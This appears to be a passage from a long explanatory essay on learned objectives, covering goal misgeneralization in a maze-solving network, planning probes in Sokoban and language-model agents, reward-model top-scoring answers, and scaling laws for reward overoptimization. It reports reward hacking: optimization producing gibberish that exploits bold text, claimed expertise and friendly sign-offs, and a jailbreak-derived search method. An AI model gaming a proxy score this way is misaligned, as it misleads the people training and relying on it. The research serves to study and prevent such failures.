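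Faces are also easier for people to judge than futures. Almost anyone can tell whether a picture shows a face, so developers can notice and fix mistakes quickly and easily. A plan for society might look good to everyone who reviews it and still have terrible results. Grace's broader case relies partly on people being able to correct mistakes. She thought the danger depended on whether people could correct imperfect AI systems faster than those systems gained influence, which she considered an empirical question. A commenter agreed that much depended on whether correction was possible, but expected any maximizer to find and exploit errors in its model of human morality.

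In *The Goodhart Game*, the forum user John_Maxwell (2019) proposed a contest that would measure this problem more directly than tests with adversarial examples. In those tests an attacker chooses an input to fool a system, whereas in the contest the system chooses the input. It receives a function's values at some points and must guess where the function is highest. Its score depends on its *regret*, which is the function's true maximum minus its true value at the chosen point. The organizers could add errors to the values they provide, or require an answer from a region where they provide few or none. They could also make most possible answers worse than doing nothing and let the system score zero by declining to answer.

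John_Maxwell suggested that human judges could supply the function, for instance by rating how much a picture looks like a cat. AlexNet's top label was correct for about 57 percent of test photographs, close to the best performance of its time. But a program that entered the contest with the static that AlexNet confidently labelled a lion would probably have scored lower than one that declined to answer.

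## A maze-solving network whose target was found and moved

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) looked for a target inside a network that acts, unlike an image classifier, which only labels pictures. The network steers a mouse through a maze toward a piece of cheese. They found activations that mark the position of the cheese, and when they changed one of them, the mouse went somewhere else. Alex Turner, who wrote about the diamond-valuing agent, supervised the project.

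The team read the target from the network's internals but didn't optimize it strongly. The mouse could only walk, and anyone could see where it ended up.

### The mouse, the cheese and the corner

Other researchers had already trained the network, which has 3.5 million weights. It receives a picture of the maze and returns a probability for each of five actions: up, down, left, right or stay. It trained on 100,000 mazes and received a reward of 10 for reaching the cheese, which ended the episode. The cheese was always somewhere in the 5-by-5 area at the top right.

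When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse sometimes walks past it and heads for the top-right corner. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralization*, in which a system competently pursues an unintended goal in situations that differ from its training.

Mini and colleagues studied 5,239 mazes with the cheese outside the training area and a fork where the mouse had to choose between the cheese and the corner. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4 percent of them. They predicted its choice with 82.4 percent accuracy from three distances: the straight line from the cheese to the corner, the number of steps from the fork to the cheese, and the straight line from the fork to the cheese. The longer any of these distances was, the less likely the mouse was to go for the cheese.

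*Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, the team's first write-up from March 2023, describes one maze in which the mouse made a detour of four squares to get the cheese. In another maze, where the cheese was farther from the corner, it did not make a detour of two. The team concluded that the network pursues more than one goal and that the situation affects which one prevails. This is a simplification, because in some mazes the mouse reaches neither the cheese nor the corner.

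### Moving the target

A layer about halfway through the network contains 128 *channels*. Each is a 16-by-16 grid of activations laid out like a map of the picture, for a total of 32,768 activations. The team moved the cheese around and looked at each channel. In eleven of them, the high values moved with the cheese.

To test what these channels do, the team ran the network on one maze but replaced the eleven channels with values from another maze. If the channels carry only the position of the cheese, this swap should change nothing when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. Across 200 mazes, the swap changed the most likely move at the fork 11 percent of the time when the cheese was in the same place, and 40 percent of the time when it was in different places. The channels therefore seem to carry mainly the position of the cheese, along with some other information.

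The team then set a single activation in channel 55 to 5.5, a strength they had tuned by hand on one maze. The mouse often walked to the matching place in the maze and ignored the real cheese. To measure how well this worked, they used the *normalized path probability*

P = (π₁ · π₂ · … · πₜ)^(1/t)

where each π is the probability that the network gives to one of the t moves on the shortest path to the target. P is a typical probability per step, so it can be much higher than the chance of arriving. If P is 0.65, the chance of walking straight along a 20-step path is 0.65^20, or about 1 in 5,500, although the mouse might also arrive after a detour.

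In 13-by-13 mazes without cheese, P averaged 0.647 over all possible targets when the team edited channel 55, and 0.695 when they edited all eleven channels. Placing real cheese on the target worked better than either edit, which suggests the network also tracks cheese in ways the team hadn't found.

The edit could change the mouse's destination, but mostly to places near its usual route. The mouse starts at the bottom left and tends to head for the top right even without the edit. For targets on that route, P was about 0.9. It fell below 0.3 for targets 25 steps away from the route, though the edit still made the mouse more likely to go there. When a commenter on the first write-up asked about the corners of the largest mazes, a team member guessed that retargeting would work about 50 percent of the time for the top left and 14 percent for the bottom right.

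### What the reading predicted

Knowing what the channels mark helped the team predict the effects of interventions in new mazes. For example, they recorded the layer's activations with and without the cheese and called the difference the "cheese vector". Subtracting it usually made the mouse ignore the cheese. A vector computed in one maze also worked in another if the cheese was within about two squares of its position in the first.

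The channels were less useful for predicting what the mouse would do without intervention. Someone who knew only that the network tracks cheese would predict that the mouse always goes to it, and would be wrong in 28.6 percent of the mazes with a fork. The team reduced this error rate to 17.6 percent by using measurements of the mazes, without the activations.

*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy* (2023) examined the last convolutional layer of the same network, much closer to its output. Many channels there correspond to simple directions such as "go up" or "go right". When the cheese was outside the training area, they often indicated the way to the top right instead of the way to the cheese. These channels are probably a better guide to the mouse's next move, but they reveal little about its destination.

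A commenter on the first write-up asked why channel 55 should count as part of the mouse's motivation, when it might just encode a belief about where the cheese is. A member of the team replied that "motivation" was shorthand for a part of the computation that "locally attracts the agent" to some place. The commenter doubted that editing beliefs would reliably control a smarter agent with complicated plans. The team member agreed, and didn't think retargeting the search of an artificial general intelligence would be practical. They were more interested in how training produces motivations.

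### Why the target has no best state

We can ask which state a system favours most only if we have a *ranking of outcomes*, a rule that compares any two possible states of the world. The household robot's tidiness score was such a rule because it gave every kitchen a number. Channel 55 instead contains a *steering target*, a place that attracts the mouse's next moves. It marks a square in the current maze but doesn't rank one maze above another.

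Three different rules for what counts as good fit the training mazes, because each maze had one piece of cheese and ended when the mouse reached it. The rules would favor different outcomes if the mouse had a machine that makes cheese. If a state is good when the mouse is on a piece of cheese, the best outcome is for it to sit on one piece forever. If every piece it reaches adds value, the best outcome is an endless supply. If a state is good when the picture shows a yellow patch at the mouse's position, yellow paint would do as well as cheese. Mini and colleagues found nothing in the network that would distinguish between these rules.

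An engineer could add a ranking by connecting the channels to a planner that counts pieces of cheese. The combined system would then have a favoured state, but that state would depend on the engineer's counting rule. Strengthening the existing signal is not a substitute, since adding the cheese vector instead of subtracting it did not change how likely the mouse was to go for the cheese. This may be because the network could already detect the cheese perfectly well.

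The mouse's choices also fit poorly with any simple ranking of outcomes. The straight-line distance to the cheese, measured through the walls, helped predict the mouse's choice even after the team accounted for the number of steps. That distance should make no difference to an agent that ranked outcomes and disliked walking, since it would care only about the steps. The evidence is modest, because leaving out the straight-line distance lowered the accuracy of the predictions only from 82.4 to 81.7 percent.

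One can always invent a score that gives 1 to whatever the mouse does and 0 to everything else. That score fits past behaviour perfectly but can't be used to predict what the mouse will do in a new maze. Researchers can also fit a utility function to a system's choices, but they would be inferring a ranking from behaviour, not finding one inside the network.

A more natural place to look is the *critic*, a part of many trained agents that estimates how much reward will follow from a given state. In *Finding the estimate of the value of a state in RL agents*, Dumas, Laurito and colleagues searched for such estimates in networks that play Pong. They had some success in the critic's late layers, but in the part that chooses moves, they could find the estimates only by training a probe on labelled examples. The agent's estimates were also poor, staying mostly even until the ball had passed the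 paddle. Because the critic in such agents guides training but doesn't choose the moves, even a perfect reading of it might not reveal what drives the behaviour.

### Plans in a network that plays Sokoban

The maze results don't show whether the network plans ahead. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) found stronger evidence of planning in a network that plays Sokoban and has no built-in planner or model of the game. In this puzzle, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets, and one bad push can make the level unsolvable.

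They trained probes to predict, for each square of the board, the direction from which the player would next step onto the square and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Either prediction could also be "never". Each probe used only the 32 activations for that square in one layer, but did far better than a probe given the board itself.

Together, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and sometimes changed when the original was blocked. When Bush and colleagues made the player stand still for five moves before starting, the probes became better at predicting what it would do afterwards, as one would expect if it was using the time to improve its plan.

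In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out part of the mechanism in a Sokoban network. Certain channels store future moves, and the weights between them extend a route one square at a time. When a route meets an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase its last few steps, which lets another route replace it.

Bush and colleagues also changed the plans. They built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the player, and 200 with a short and a long route for a box. To the network's activations, they added the directions their probes had learned, marking the short route as "never" and pointing toward the long one. Depending on the layer, this made the player take the long route in 90 to 99 percent of levels, compared with 28 to 34 percent for random directions of similar size. Boxes took the long route in 56 to 81 percent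 of levels, compared with 4 to 32 percent for random directions.

This is better evidence than the maze experiment that a reading drives behaviour. But an intervention counted as successful only if the player still solved the level, so the successful edits changed its plan without changing the outcome. Researchers can read the plan to predict which way a box will go, although they can already predict where it will end up from the rules of Sokoban and the player's record of solving levels. The best state has every box on a target, and a stronger optimizer could only reach it sooner or more reliably.

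### A goal square in a language model

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for goals and plans in GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI. They gave it grids 7 to 15 squares wide, written as text, and told it to move to a goal square one step at a time.

A small neural network probe identified the contents of about 70 to 75 percent of the squares from activations recorded before the model began its reasoning. A linear probe identified only 39 percent on 11-by-11 grids, so the model doesn't seem to encode its map linearly. The neural network probe recognized the true goal square 83 to 99 percent of the time, but it also labelled neighbouring squares as the goal. Its best guess was less than two steps off on average, even on the largest grids. Accuracy across the whole map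 fell from 75 to 60 percent after the model had reasoned about its move.

The decoded map helped explain some of the model's mistakes. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, an average of 57.9 percent would have been right on the decoded one. But overall, about 87 percent of the model's moves were right on the real grid, compared with 82.5 percent on the decoded one, so the probe probably missed some of the model's information about the maze.

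Plans were harder to recover. The best probe predicted the next move correctly 66.5 percent of the time after reasoning, compared with 25 percent for guessing. Its best result for predicting all of the next five moves was 7.3 percent, before reasoning, compared with 0.1 percent for guessing.

Changing the model's behaviour through these activations was harder still. Arghal and colleagues replaced activations with ones from a grid where the agent or the goal was elsewhere. The model's moves changed only when they did this in every layer at once and at certain positions in the text. Replacing activations in a single layer, at the positions where the probes had worked, had no effect. The probes found information in the model, but the experiment didn't establish that the model used it there.

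In this case the goal also came from the prompt. The probe could show roughly where the model located the square it had been told to reach, but not why the model followed the instruction or what else influenced its moves. Keys, for example, clearly influenced them. When a grid contained a key but no door, the model picked up the useless key in 17 percent of attempts, and 75 percent of its wasted moves were toward the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

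### When there is a favoured state to predict

*High-level interpretability* (2023) describes an internal objective as something an AI uses to choose actions by predicting their results. To find a state that a network favours, researchers would therefore need to locate its predictions of where its plans would lead, and whatever it uses to compare them. The Sokoban network represents routes and replaces blocked ones, but Bush and colleagues didn't isolate a score for finished boards.

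Swapping the scores of two predicted outcomes would test whether this comparison drives the system's choices. The comparison would also have to be consistent. If a system chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, none of the three is its favourite. Researchers could test for such a cycle in the maze by offering the mouse different pairs of targets at the same distances. If its choice between two targets depends on where it starts, the researchers would have to rank the journeys as well as the targets.

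Even a consistent ranking might have no highest-ranked outcome. If the system ranks a world higher for each extra piece of cheese, only the limits on what it can make determine where it stops. Researchers would need to know those limits, whether the ranking depends on the final state or on a total that builds up over time, and how the system scores states unlike any it met in training.

If different goals take over in different situations, as they seem to in the maze, a powerful system could change which goal is in control by changing its situation. A mouse that could rebuild its maze might move the cheese closer to the corner, where its training made cheese more attractive, or it might wall the cheese off so that it could go to the corner without being diverted. To predict which it would do, researchers would need to know which goal controls the mouse when it starts to build.

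## Reward models searched for their highest-scoring answers

Unlike the maze-solving network, which had a target but no ranking of outcomes, a reward model is built to rank answers. Anyone with a copy can try as many answers as they have the computing power for and list the ones that score highest. The score is the network's output, so nobody has to find the objective among the activations. But it is still a learned objective without an explicit formula, and developers optimize language models against it.

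### Every possible one-word answer

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, used ten open reward models to score every possible one-*token* answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Tokens are the pieces from which a language model builds text, such as words, parts of words, emoji and scraps of computer code. The models had vocabularies of about 128,000 or 256,000 tokens, few enough to score them all. Nine of the models were in the top twenty on the public leaderboard RewardBench, and the tenth ranked highest there among models with 2 billion parameters (weights).

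These are some of the highest-scoring answers from two models by the same developer, leaving out repeats that differ only in capitals or punctuation:

| Model with 2 billion parameters | Score | Model with 3 billion parameters | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOVE | 4.56 | freedom | 3.36 |
| felicity | 4.47 | LOVE | 3.25 |
| sonder | 4.22 | LIFE | 3.20 |
| Wonder | 4.19 | CONNECTION | 2.97 |
| HOPE | 4.16 | imagination | 2.84 |

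"Sonder", which ranked third, is a word the writer John Koenig made up in 2012 for the realization that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own. It is an odd answer but not an alarming one. Christian and colleagues thought the second list looked more individualistic, with "opportunity" and "discovery" also near the top.

In all ten models, most tokens scored low and a few scored far higher. In the smaller model, "LOVE" scored about 7 standard deviations above the average token, whereas the highest of 256,000 draws from a normal distribution would typically be about 4.5 above the mean. The upper tail is heavy, but here it seems to consist mostly of good answers rather than large errors.

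The two lists differ more at the bottom. The smaller model gave its lowest scores to slurs and words for violent crimes, while the larger model gave its lowest scores mostly to fragments of code such as ".assertFalse". Christian and colleagues suggest that the smaller model was influenced more by training for harmlessness and the larger model more by training for helpfulness. They could not check this, because developers of reward models document their training data poorly.

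### How much the models disagree

To compare the ten reward models with people, Christian and colleagues used EloEverything, a website where visitors see two Wikipedia topics and choose which they rank higher. They collected 1.8 million choices by about 12,500 users, covering more than 7,000 topics, and had the models score each topic as an answer to a similar question.

Five of the models gave their highest score to "Unconditional love". For others, the top answer was "Compassion" or "Imagination". One model scored "Sports bra" highest, and another *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, a book about minds and mathematics. These last two models were both in RewardBench's top twenty, so a model can do well on ordinary comparisons and still give its highest score to an odd answer.

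The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. The average τ was 0.55 between two models, which means they put about 78 percent of pairs of items in the same order, and 0.29 between a model and the website's users, or about 65 percent of pairs. Guessing would give 50 percent. The users ranked "Universe" first, but the models ranked it 320th on average.

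The gap between models and people is hard to interpret because the website's users aren't a representative sample, they saw pictures, and they were asked "Which do you rank higher?", which isn't quite the question the models received. These differences can't explain the disagreement among the models, which all scored the same answers to the same question. Even a careful list of one model's highest-scoring answers would therefore be of rather little use for predicting those of another model trained for the same purpose.

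Reward models disagree partly because they were built from different language models and seem to keep some of those models' tendencies. Reward models with similar positions on RewardBench tended to rank tokens similarly, but the starting model also affected the rankings.

One such habit may be a preference for common words. More frequent words scored higher in eight of the ten models when the question asked for the "greatest" thing, and in all ten when it asked for the "best". This is partly because positive words are more common in English. When the analysis controlled for how positive each word is, the effect remained in five models for "greatest", two for "best" and eight for "worst". So the bias is real, but it varies by model and question.

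### Asking for the worst thing instead

Replacing "greatest" with "best" barely changed the scores. Asking for the worst thing ever raised the scores of negative words but didn't reverse the ranking. It should have reversed if the score reflected how well each thing's goodness matched the question. Many tokens scored badly on both questions, and a few scored well on both, including "depends", "impossible" and, again, "sonder".

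The scores therefore combine at least two things: how well a word fits the question and how acceptable it is as an answer to anything. An evasive answer like "depends" does well on the second. The reward model learned to compare answers, so its ranking is not necessarily a ranking of things in the world. A high score for the answer "love" doesn't mean the model would give a high score to a description of a world with more love in it.

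A more serious problem is that reward models give very low scores to the names of some groups of people. The 3-billion-parameter model gave "homosexuals" the second-lowest score of any token in its vocabulary, below "jihadists". "Black people" came about 203rd in the website's ranking, but its average rank among the reward models was 6,591st. Christian and colleagues think this probably happened because the names of these groups appear unusually often in the offensive answers that labellers rejected, so the models learned to give low scores to the names themselves.

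A language model optimized against such a score would be rewarded for not mentioning these groups, even where a good answer would mention them. Reading the list of top answers would not reveal this, because answers that leave the groups out would look just as warm and harmless. To predict what an optimizer will do with a learned score, researchers also need to check what it will remove.

### Searching through longer answers

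Scoring every long answer is infeasible, because a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens allows about 10^108 answers that are 20 tokens long. Christian and colleagues instead adapted *Greedy Coordinate Gradient*, a method that other researchers had developed to find text that gets around a language model's safety training. It starts with a string of tokens and repeatedly uses the gradient to suggest swaps that might raise the score, without changing the number of tokens. Christian and colleagues ran this search only on the 2-billion-parameter model, and it can miss the true maximum.

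With three tokens, the search found "LOVE" with a pair of asterisks on either side, which marks bold text in many chat programs. This scored 9.05, up from 4.56 for the bare word, and a version with "LIFE" scored 9.45. The average token scores about −5.3, so choosing "LOVE" over an average token adds about 10 points. The asterisks add another 4.5, almost half as much, although they have nothing to do with what is great.

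Then they dropped the instruction to answer in one word and searched through longer strings. The highest-scoring example they report for the best thing ever, at 9.68, is "Ultimate answer & undervalued: ** authentic Love.** Keep it imperfections beautiful Cheers friend!" For the worst thing ever, one search returned "PHD HERE Never measurable, debated,& addressed repeatedly. ** This famous response WINS!" Emoji and statements that the question is subjective were both common in the results.

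These are clearly not good answers, but they contain pieces of answers that people like, such as a friendly closing, a claim of expertise, bold type and an admission that opinions differ. Similarly, the patterned images that AlexNet confidently labelled as baseballs had a baseball's stitching but no ball. The search for high-scoring answers combined features that usually accompany good answers, but the score didn't require the result to be a good answer.

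### A curve that rises and then falls

Listing the top answers shows where a strong enough search ends up, but not how far a reward model can be optimized before the answers get worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) tried to measure that in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*.

Gao and colleagues needed an enormous number of judgments, which would have been too expensive to collect from people. They instead used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, to compare pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimized answers against a small model, the proxy, and treated the gold model's score as the true score.

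They optimized by reinforcement learning and by *best-of-n selection*, which takes the answer the proxy scores highest out of n from an unchanged language model. They used the KL divergence to measure how far each method had moved from the original language model. The divergence is the logarithm of how many times more likely an answer has become, averaged over the optimized system's answers. A system that always gives an answer the original gave once in 100 tries has a divergence of ln 100, or about 4.6.

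For best-of-n, the divergence follows from n alone. Let u be the fraction of the original model's answers that score lower than a given answer. Choosing the best of n makes that answer n·u^(n−1) times as likely as before. Averaging the logarithm of this over the winning answers gives

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

so after the first few candidates, each tenfold increase in n adds about 2.3. Gao and colleagues took the square root of the divergence and called it d. They found that the average true score R, measured from the original model's average, followed

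R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n

R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

α determines how quickly the true score rises at first, and β determines how strongly the curve bends downward. Both depend on the method and the reward model.

Suppose that α is 1 and β is 0.25 for a best-of-n search, and that one unit of true score is one standard deviation:

| Answers to choose from (n) | d | True score |
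|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 4.00 | 0 |

The true score peaks at d = α/2β = 2, which corresponds to taking the answer with the highest proxy score out of about 147. It returns to zero at d = α/β = 4, where the top-scoring answer out of 24 million is on average no better than the first answer the model writes.

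With the same invented numbers, the reinforcement-learning curve would peak at d = e³, or about 20. Reinforcement learning moves the model much further from its starting point for the same gain, so a given d represents less optimization than it would in best-of-n, and the later peak doesn't mean that reinforcement learning is ten times safer. When Gao and colleagues plotted the true score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike. They concluded that KL divergence is a poor way to compare how strongly different methods optimize.

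Gao and colleagues attributed the downward bend mostly to extremal Goodhart. If longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may learn to reward length even when extra words no longer help. Larger reward models had a smaller β, and more training data also helped. A larger language model did not make the problem worse, since the true score peaked at almost the same divergence for models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. A KL penalty, the usual safeguard in RLHF, did not improve the true score available at a given divergence. It worked like stopping training early, although they warned that this result might depend on their settings.

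### Can mild optimization predict the turn?

Suppose engineers have tried only small searches and want to predict when the true score will start to fall. In the example, they would have to estimate β from the slight bend at the beginning of the curve, and a small error in measuring the scores there could make the prediction very wrong. If β were 0.2 instead of 0.25, the true score with four answers would be 0.67 instead of 0.64, but it would peak at about 1,400 answers instead of 147 and return to zero at about 200 billion instead of 24 million.

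Reinforcement learning is at least as sensitive, because its peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1). The same change in β would move the peak from 20 to 55. Gao and colleagues also think the reinforcement-learning formula is probably wrong for very small d, where it implies an infinitely steep rise. Engineers would most like to fit the formula in that range.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing searches of up to 1,000 answers, then ran searches of up to 60,000 and found that it still fit. This was a proper test, but a search of 1,000 answers isn't mild. In the worked example it is already well past the peak, so a test like this would show that the formula can predict how a fall continues once it has begun. The formula's return to zero at 24 million answers is far outside the range they tested.

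Researchers may be able to predict the turn better by optimizing hard against reward models of several sizes, seeing where each curve turns, and estimating the peak for another size. They can make this estimate because α and β change smoothly with the size of the reward model. Gao and colleagues used this method for best-of-n. However, it requires a trustworthy source of true scores under strong optimization, which researchers would not have for an objective like human flourishing.

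The gold model in this experiment was itself a reward model, with errors of its own. One test question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From 10 answers, a small proxy model picked "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. From 100, the proxy picked a description of a tornado, which the gold model scored at −0.34. From 30,000, it picked a statement about potholes damaging passing vehicles, which the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than "A sponge".

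On this riddle, the supposed true score eventually recovered while the answer was still wrong. One riddle doesn't overturn the averages over many questions, which are much smoother. But the curves measure how far a small reward model departs from a larger one, and the two may share mistakes. Gao and colleagues acknowledged that their setup doesn't capture the gap between the labels and what people want. They also advised caution about extrapolating, because their language models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately and stronger ones might break the pattern.

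### Later tests of the curves

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits results from training methods that skip the reward model and adjust a language model directly on comparisons between answers. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. The true score was how often OpenAI's GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers to answers from the dataset, so the judge was again a language model. Correcting for the length of answers did not stop this score from declining and may have made the decline worse.

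Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias returned to Gao's setup with newer and larger models in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (September 2026). Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, their proxies had between 0.6 and 4 billion, and each proxy chose from up to 8,192 answers. They asked how the highest true score a search can reach depends on M, the number of comparisons the proxy learned from. Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for this.

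Aouad and colleagues found that the peak grows roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, √(log M) accounted for 99.2 percent of the variation in the peaks, compared with 80.3 percent for √M. Plain log M did almost as well, at 99.0 percent, and slightly better in two tests with noisy labels, so the evidence for slow growth is much stronger than the evidence for the square root. Increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only about 40 percent.

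They also derived a limit from a simple model in which the true scores of answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the KL divergence is at most K, and a fraction p of all answers is relevant to a given question, the average gain can't exceed

σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The first part limits how far the system can search, and the second limits how much it can learn from the comparisons. Once K exceeds log(1 + 2pM), more search can't raise the overall limit. This gives engineers a rule for how much to increase optimization as the data grows, without having to fit a curve to find where it bends.

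But the model more readily explains why the true score would stop rising than why it would fall. If the proxy gives each answer its expected true score given the comparisons, optimizing it harder can never lower the average true score in this model. A decline requires a proxy that estimates those expected scores incorrectly from its data, and the limit doesn't measure the size of that error. The real scores in the experiment also weren't quite normally distributed, and the labels didn't come from people.

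In *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, Reddy and Karmakar (2026) had a system search for short programs that turn given inputs into given outputs. They judged each program by running it and counting the correct outputs, rather than with a model. A very simple learned scorer rated each program using only the operations it contained, which of them were adjacent, and its length.

A randomly chosen program got 7.9 percent of the outputs right. Choosing the best of 2,048 programs by running them raised this to 83.1 percent. With the learned scorer, accuracy peaked at around 512 programs and fell to 10.4 percent at 2,048, while the winner's learned score kept rising. But in a second test, with about 10 billion possible programs, accuracy with the learned scorer levelled off and did not fall in searches of up to 4,096 programs.

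The best-of-n formula can't level off permanently if β is above zero, because the −βd² term eventually dominates. A larger search might have reached the decline, or the formula may not suit this task. Either way, the peak and decline aren't guaranteed to appear at the pressures researchers can apply. The experiment is small and its scorer is much cruder than a reward model, so it is better evidence of what can happen than of how often it happens.

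In another experiment, Reddy and Karmakar used reinforcement learning against a fixed reward model. The reward model's score climbed while the reward from actually running the programs fell by 90 percent. When they kept retraining the reward model on real results for 10 percent of the programs, the final true reward was six times as high as without retraining. A judge's correlation with the real results was a poor guide to how well optimizing against it worked. Some language models acting as judges had a correlation of only about 0.12, yet using them to choose the best of 32 programs gave 74 percent of what a perfect judge would have achieved.

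### Why the top words look harmless

A search over 256,000 single tokens is large by Gao's standards. If the original model had picked tokens uniformly at random, choosing the best of them all would correspond to a KL divergence of about 12.5, compared with 10 for a best-of-60,000 search. But the number of candidates can't explain why this search produced "LOVE" while a choice among only 100 sampled answers produced the tornado.

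The choice of question explains some of the difference. Many words are reasonable answers to "what is the greatest thing ever", and Christian and colleagues found that positive words scored higher in general, so a reward model that had learned little more than which words are pleasant would do well. The riddle has few correct answers, and a fluent but wrong sentence about swirling wind and holes has much in common with one of them. The proxy in the riddle example also had only 12 million parameters, so larger models might not make that mistake.

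A single word also leaves little room for the features that reward models overvalue, such as length, a claim to hold a doctorate, or good wishes to a friend at the end. Longer answers can combine all of these, and far more of those combinations are bad than good. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes strong optimization as pushing a system toward outputs that were rare in the scorer's training data, where superficial signs of quality dominate the score. A reward model's training data contains plenty of text about love, but probably nothing like the string about imperfections and cheers.

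The two searches over long answers also failed differently. Gao's best-of-n candidates all came from a language model, so even the worst of the highest-scoring answers were readable sentences. The gradient search could use any tokens and returned near-gibberish. Training a language model against a reward model probably gives results between these two, because reinforcement learning can move the model well beyond what it would originally have written, but does so in small steps from ordinary text.

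Comparing several reward models could help catch the failures. If one model gives a string a very high score and others don't, the score may come from a quirk of that model. Aouad and colleagues cite earlier work in which combining reward models reduced the damage from overoptimization. A second model would be a good check on "Sports bra". It would help much less with an error that most models share, and the low rank of "Black people" is an average over all ten models.

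## A language model trained against a reading of factuality features

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire, an interpretability company, wanted to reduce *hallucinations*, claims that a language model invents and states as fact. In *Features as Rewards*, they read a score from a language model's activations and trained the model to raise it, whereas researchers in the reward model experiments optimized a network's output.

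This experiment is among the closest to optimizing an objective read from a network's internals. But the researchers chose accuracy as the concept, built a read-out for it and trained the model to produce a high reading. Accuracy was not an internal target that the model was already pursuing.

### From labels to a reward

The model was Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open-weight model from Google. It wrote four answers to each of about 20,000 training prompts for long, detailed answers on subjects such as medicine, law and people's lives. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, picked out the checkable claims in these answers and looked them up on the web. Of about 5 million claims, it judged 65 percent supported and 23 percent unsupported, and left the rest undecided.

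Gemma then received each unsupported claim again and either maintained, corrected or retracted it. Gemini graded the corrections and retractions. Only 15 percent of the corrections fixed the error without adding a new one, while 69 percent of the retractions withdrew the right claim.

Prasad and colleagues trained four probes on these labels. One finds where each claim begins and ends, and another estimates the probability that the claim is invented. The other two, which supply the reward, estimate the probability that a correction fixes the claim and the probability that a retraction properly withdraws it.

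During reinforcement learning, Gemma writes answers and a frozen copy of the original Gemma reads them. If the probes on the copy's activations give a claim at least a 70 percent chance of being invented, the model in training writes 32 responses to it. The frozen copy reads these too, and training makes the responses with higher rewards more likely. The reward is roughly

reward = legibility × substance × probe score

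The original Gemma judges legibility and substance by reading the text. An unreadable, badly formatted or overlong response gets −0.2, and a vague one gets 0. Otherwise a correction gets its probe score, kept between 0.1 and 0.95, with a cap of 0.65 if a stricter check finds it too unspecific. Retractions are easier to write, so their reward is only about

0.65 × (probe score − λ)

where λ goes up when more than 40 percent of responses are retractions and down when fewer are. If λ is 0, a probe score of 0.8 earns 0.8 for a correction and 0.52 for a retraction.

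Training ran for 360 steps of 32,768 responses each, or about 12 million responses in all. Prasad and colleagues estimate that the rewards for the first 300 steps cost about $3,800, and that web searches by Gemini would have cost at least $344,000.

### Where the 58 percent comes from

On 999 new prompts, the full system reduced hallucinations by 58 percent. It used best-of-32 selection, in which the model writes 32 responses to a flagged claim, takes the most common action among them, and keeps the response of that kind with the highest probe score. These are averages over three runs:

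| Stage | Invented claims per answer | Contribution to the reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 | |
| Trained model, without inserted responses | 15.8 | 10 points |
| Corrections and retractions inserted as the model writes | 9.6 | 35 points |
| Net effect of the claims they resolve | 7.4 | 13 points |

The largest part comes from inserting the responses into the text, because a model that has just corrected a mistake is less likely to build on it and may become more careful in general. The final 13 points are a net figure, because in an average answer the responses resolved 3.1 invented claims but wrongly challenged 0.9 true ones.

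Much of this reduction doesn't require optimizing against the reading. The original Gemma achieved a reduction of about 31 percent with the same monitoring and inserted responses. *Features as Rewards*, a shorter account on Goodfire's website, attributes 24.9 points to the insertions' effect on later text. Training Gemma to imitate the labelled examples, without any reward, gave a 39 percent reduction in a single run.

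Without inserted responses, the trained model made 63.4 claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training, so its result did not come from saying less. In a blind comparison of answers from the two models, Gemini chose the trained model's 50.9 percent of the time.

### Looking for a downturn

The paper's best test for overoptimization uses the original Gemma, with no reinforcement learning, and selects from more and more candidate responses. The two middle columns give percentages of correctly flagged claims, and the last column gives the percentage of true claims that the monitor flagged by mistake.

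| Candidates | Invented claim fixed | Invented claim properly retracted | True claim left standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.2 | 12.9 | 37.1 |
| 4 | 7.3 | 16.2 | 14.9 |
| 16 | 10.2 | 18.6 | 4.8 |
| 64 | 12.4 | 19.9 | 1.4 |
| 256 | 14.0 | 20.4 | 0.5 |

The graded quality of the responses to invented claims keeps rising, without the decline that Gao and colleagues found for small reward models. But Gao and colleagues tried 60,000 candidates, compared with 256 here. The 256 candidates also came from the same model that wrote the probes' training examples, so they stayed within the range the probes were trained on. And the probes learned from far more labels, about 490,000 graded corrections and 138,000 graded retractions.

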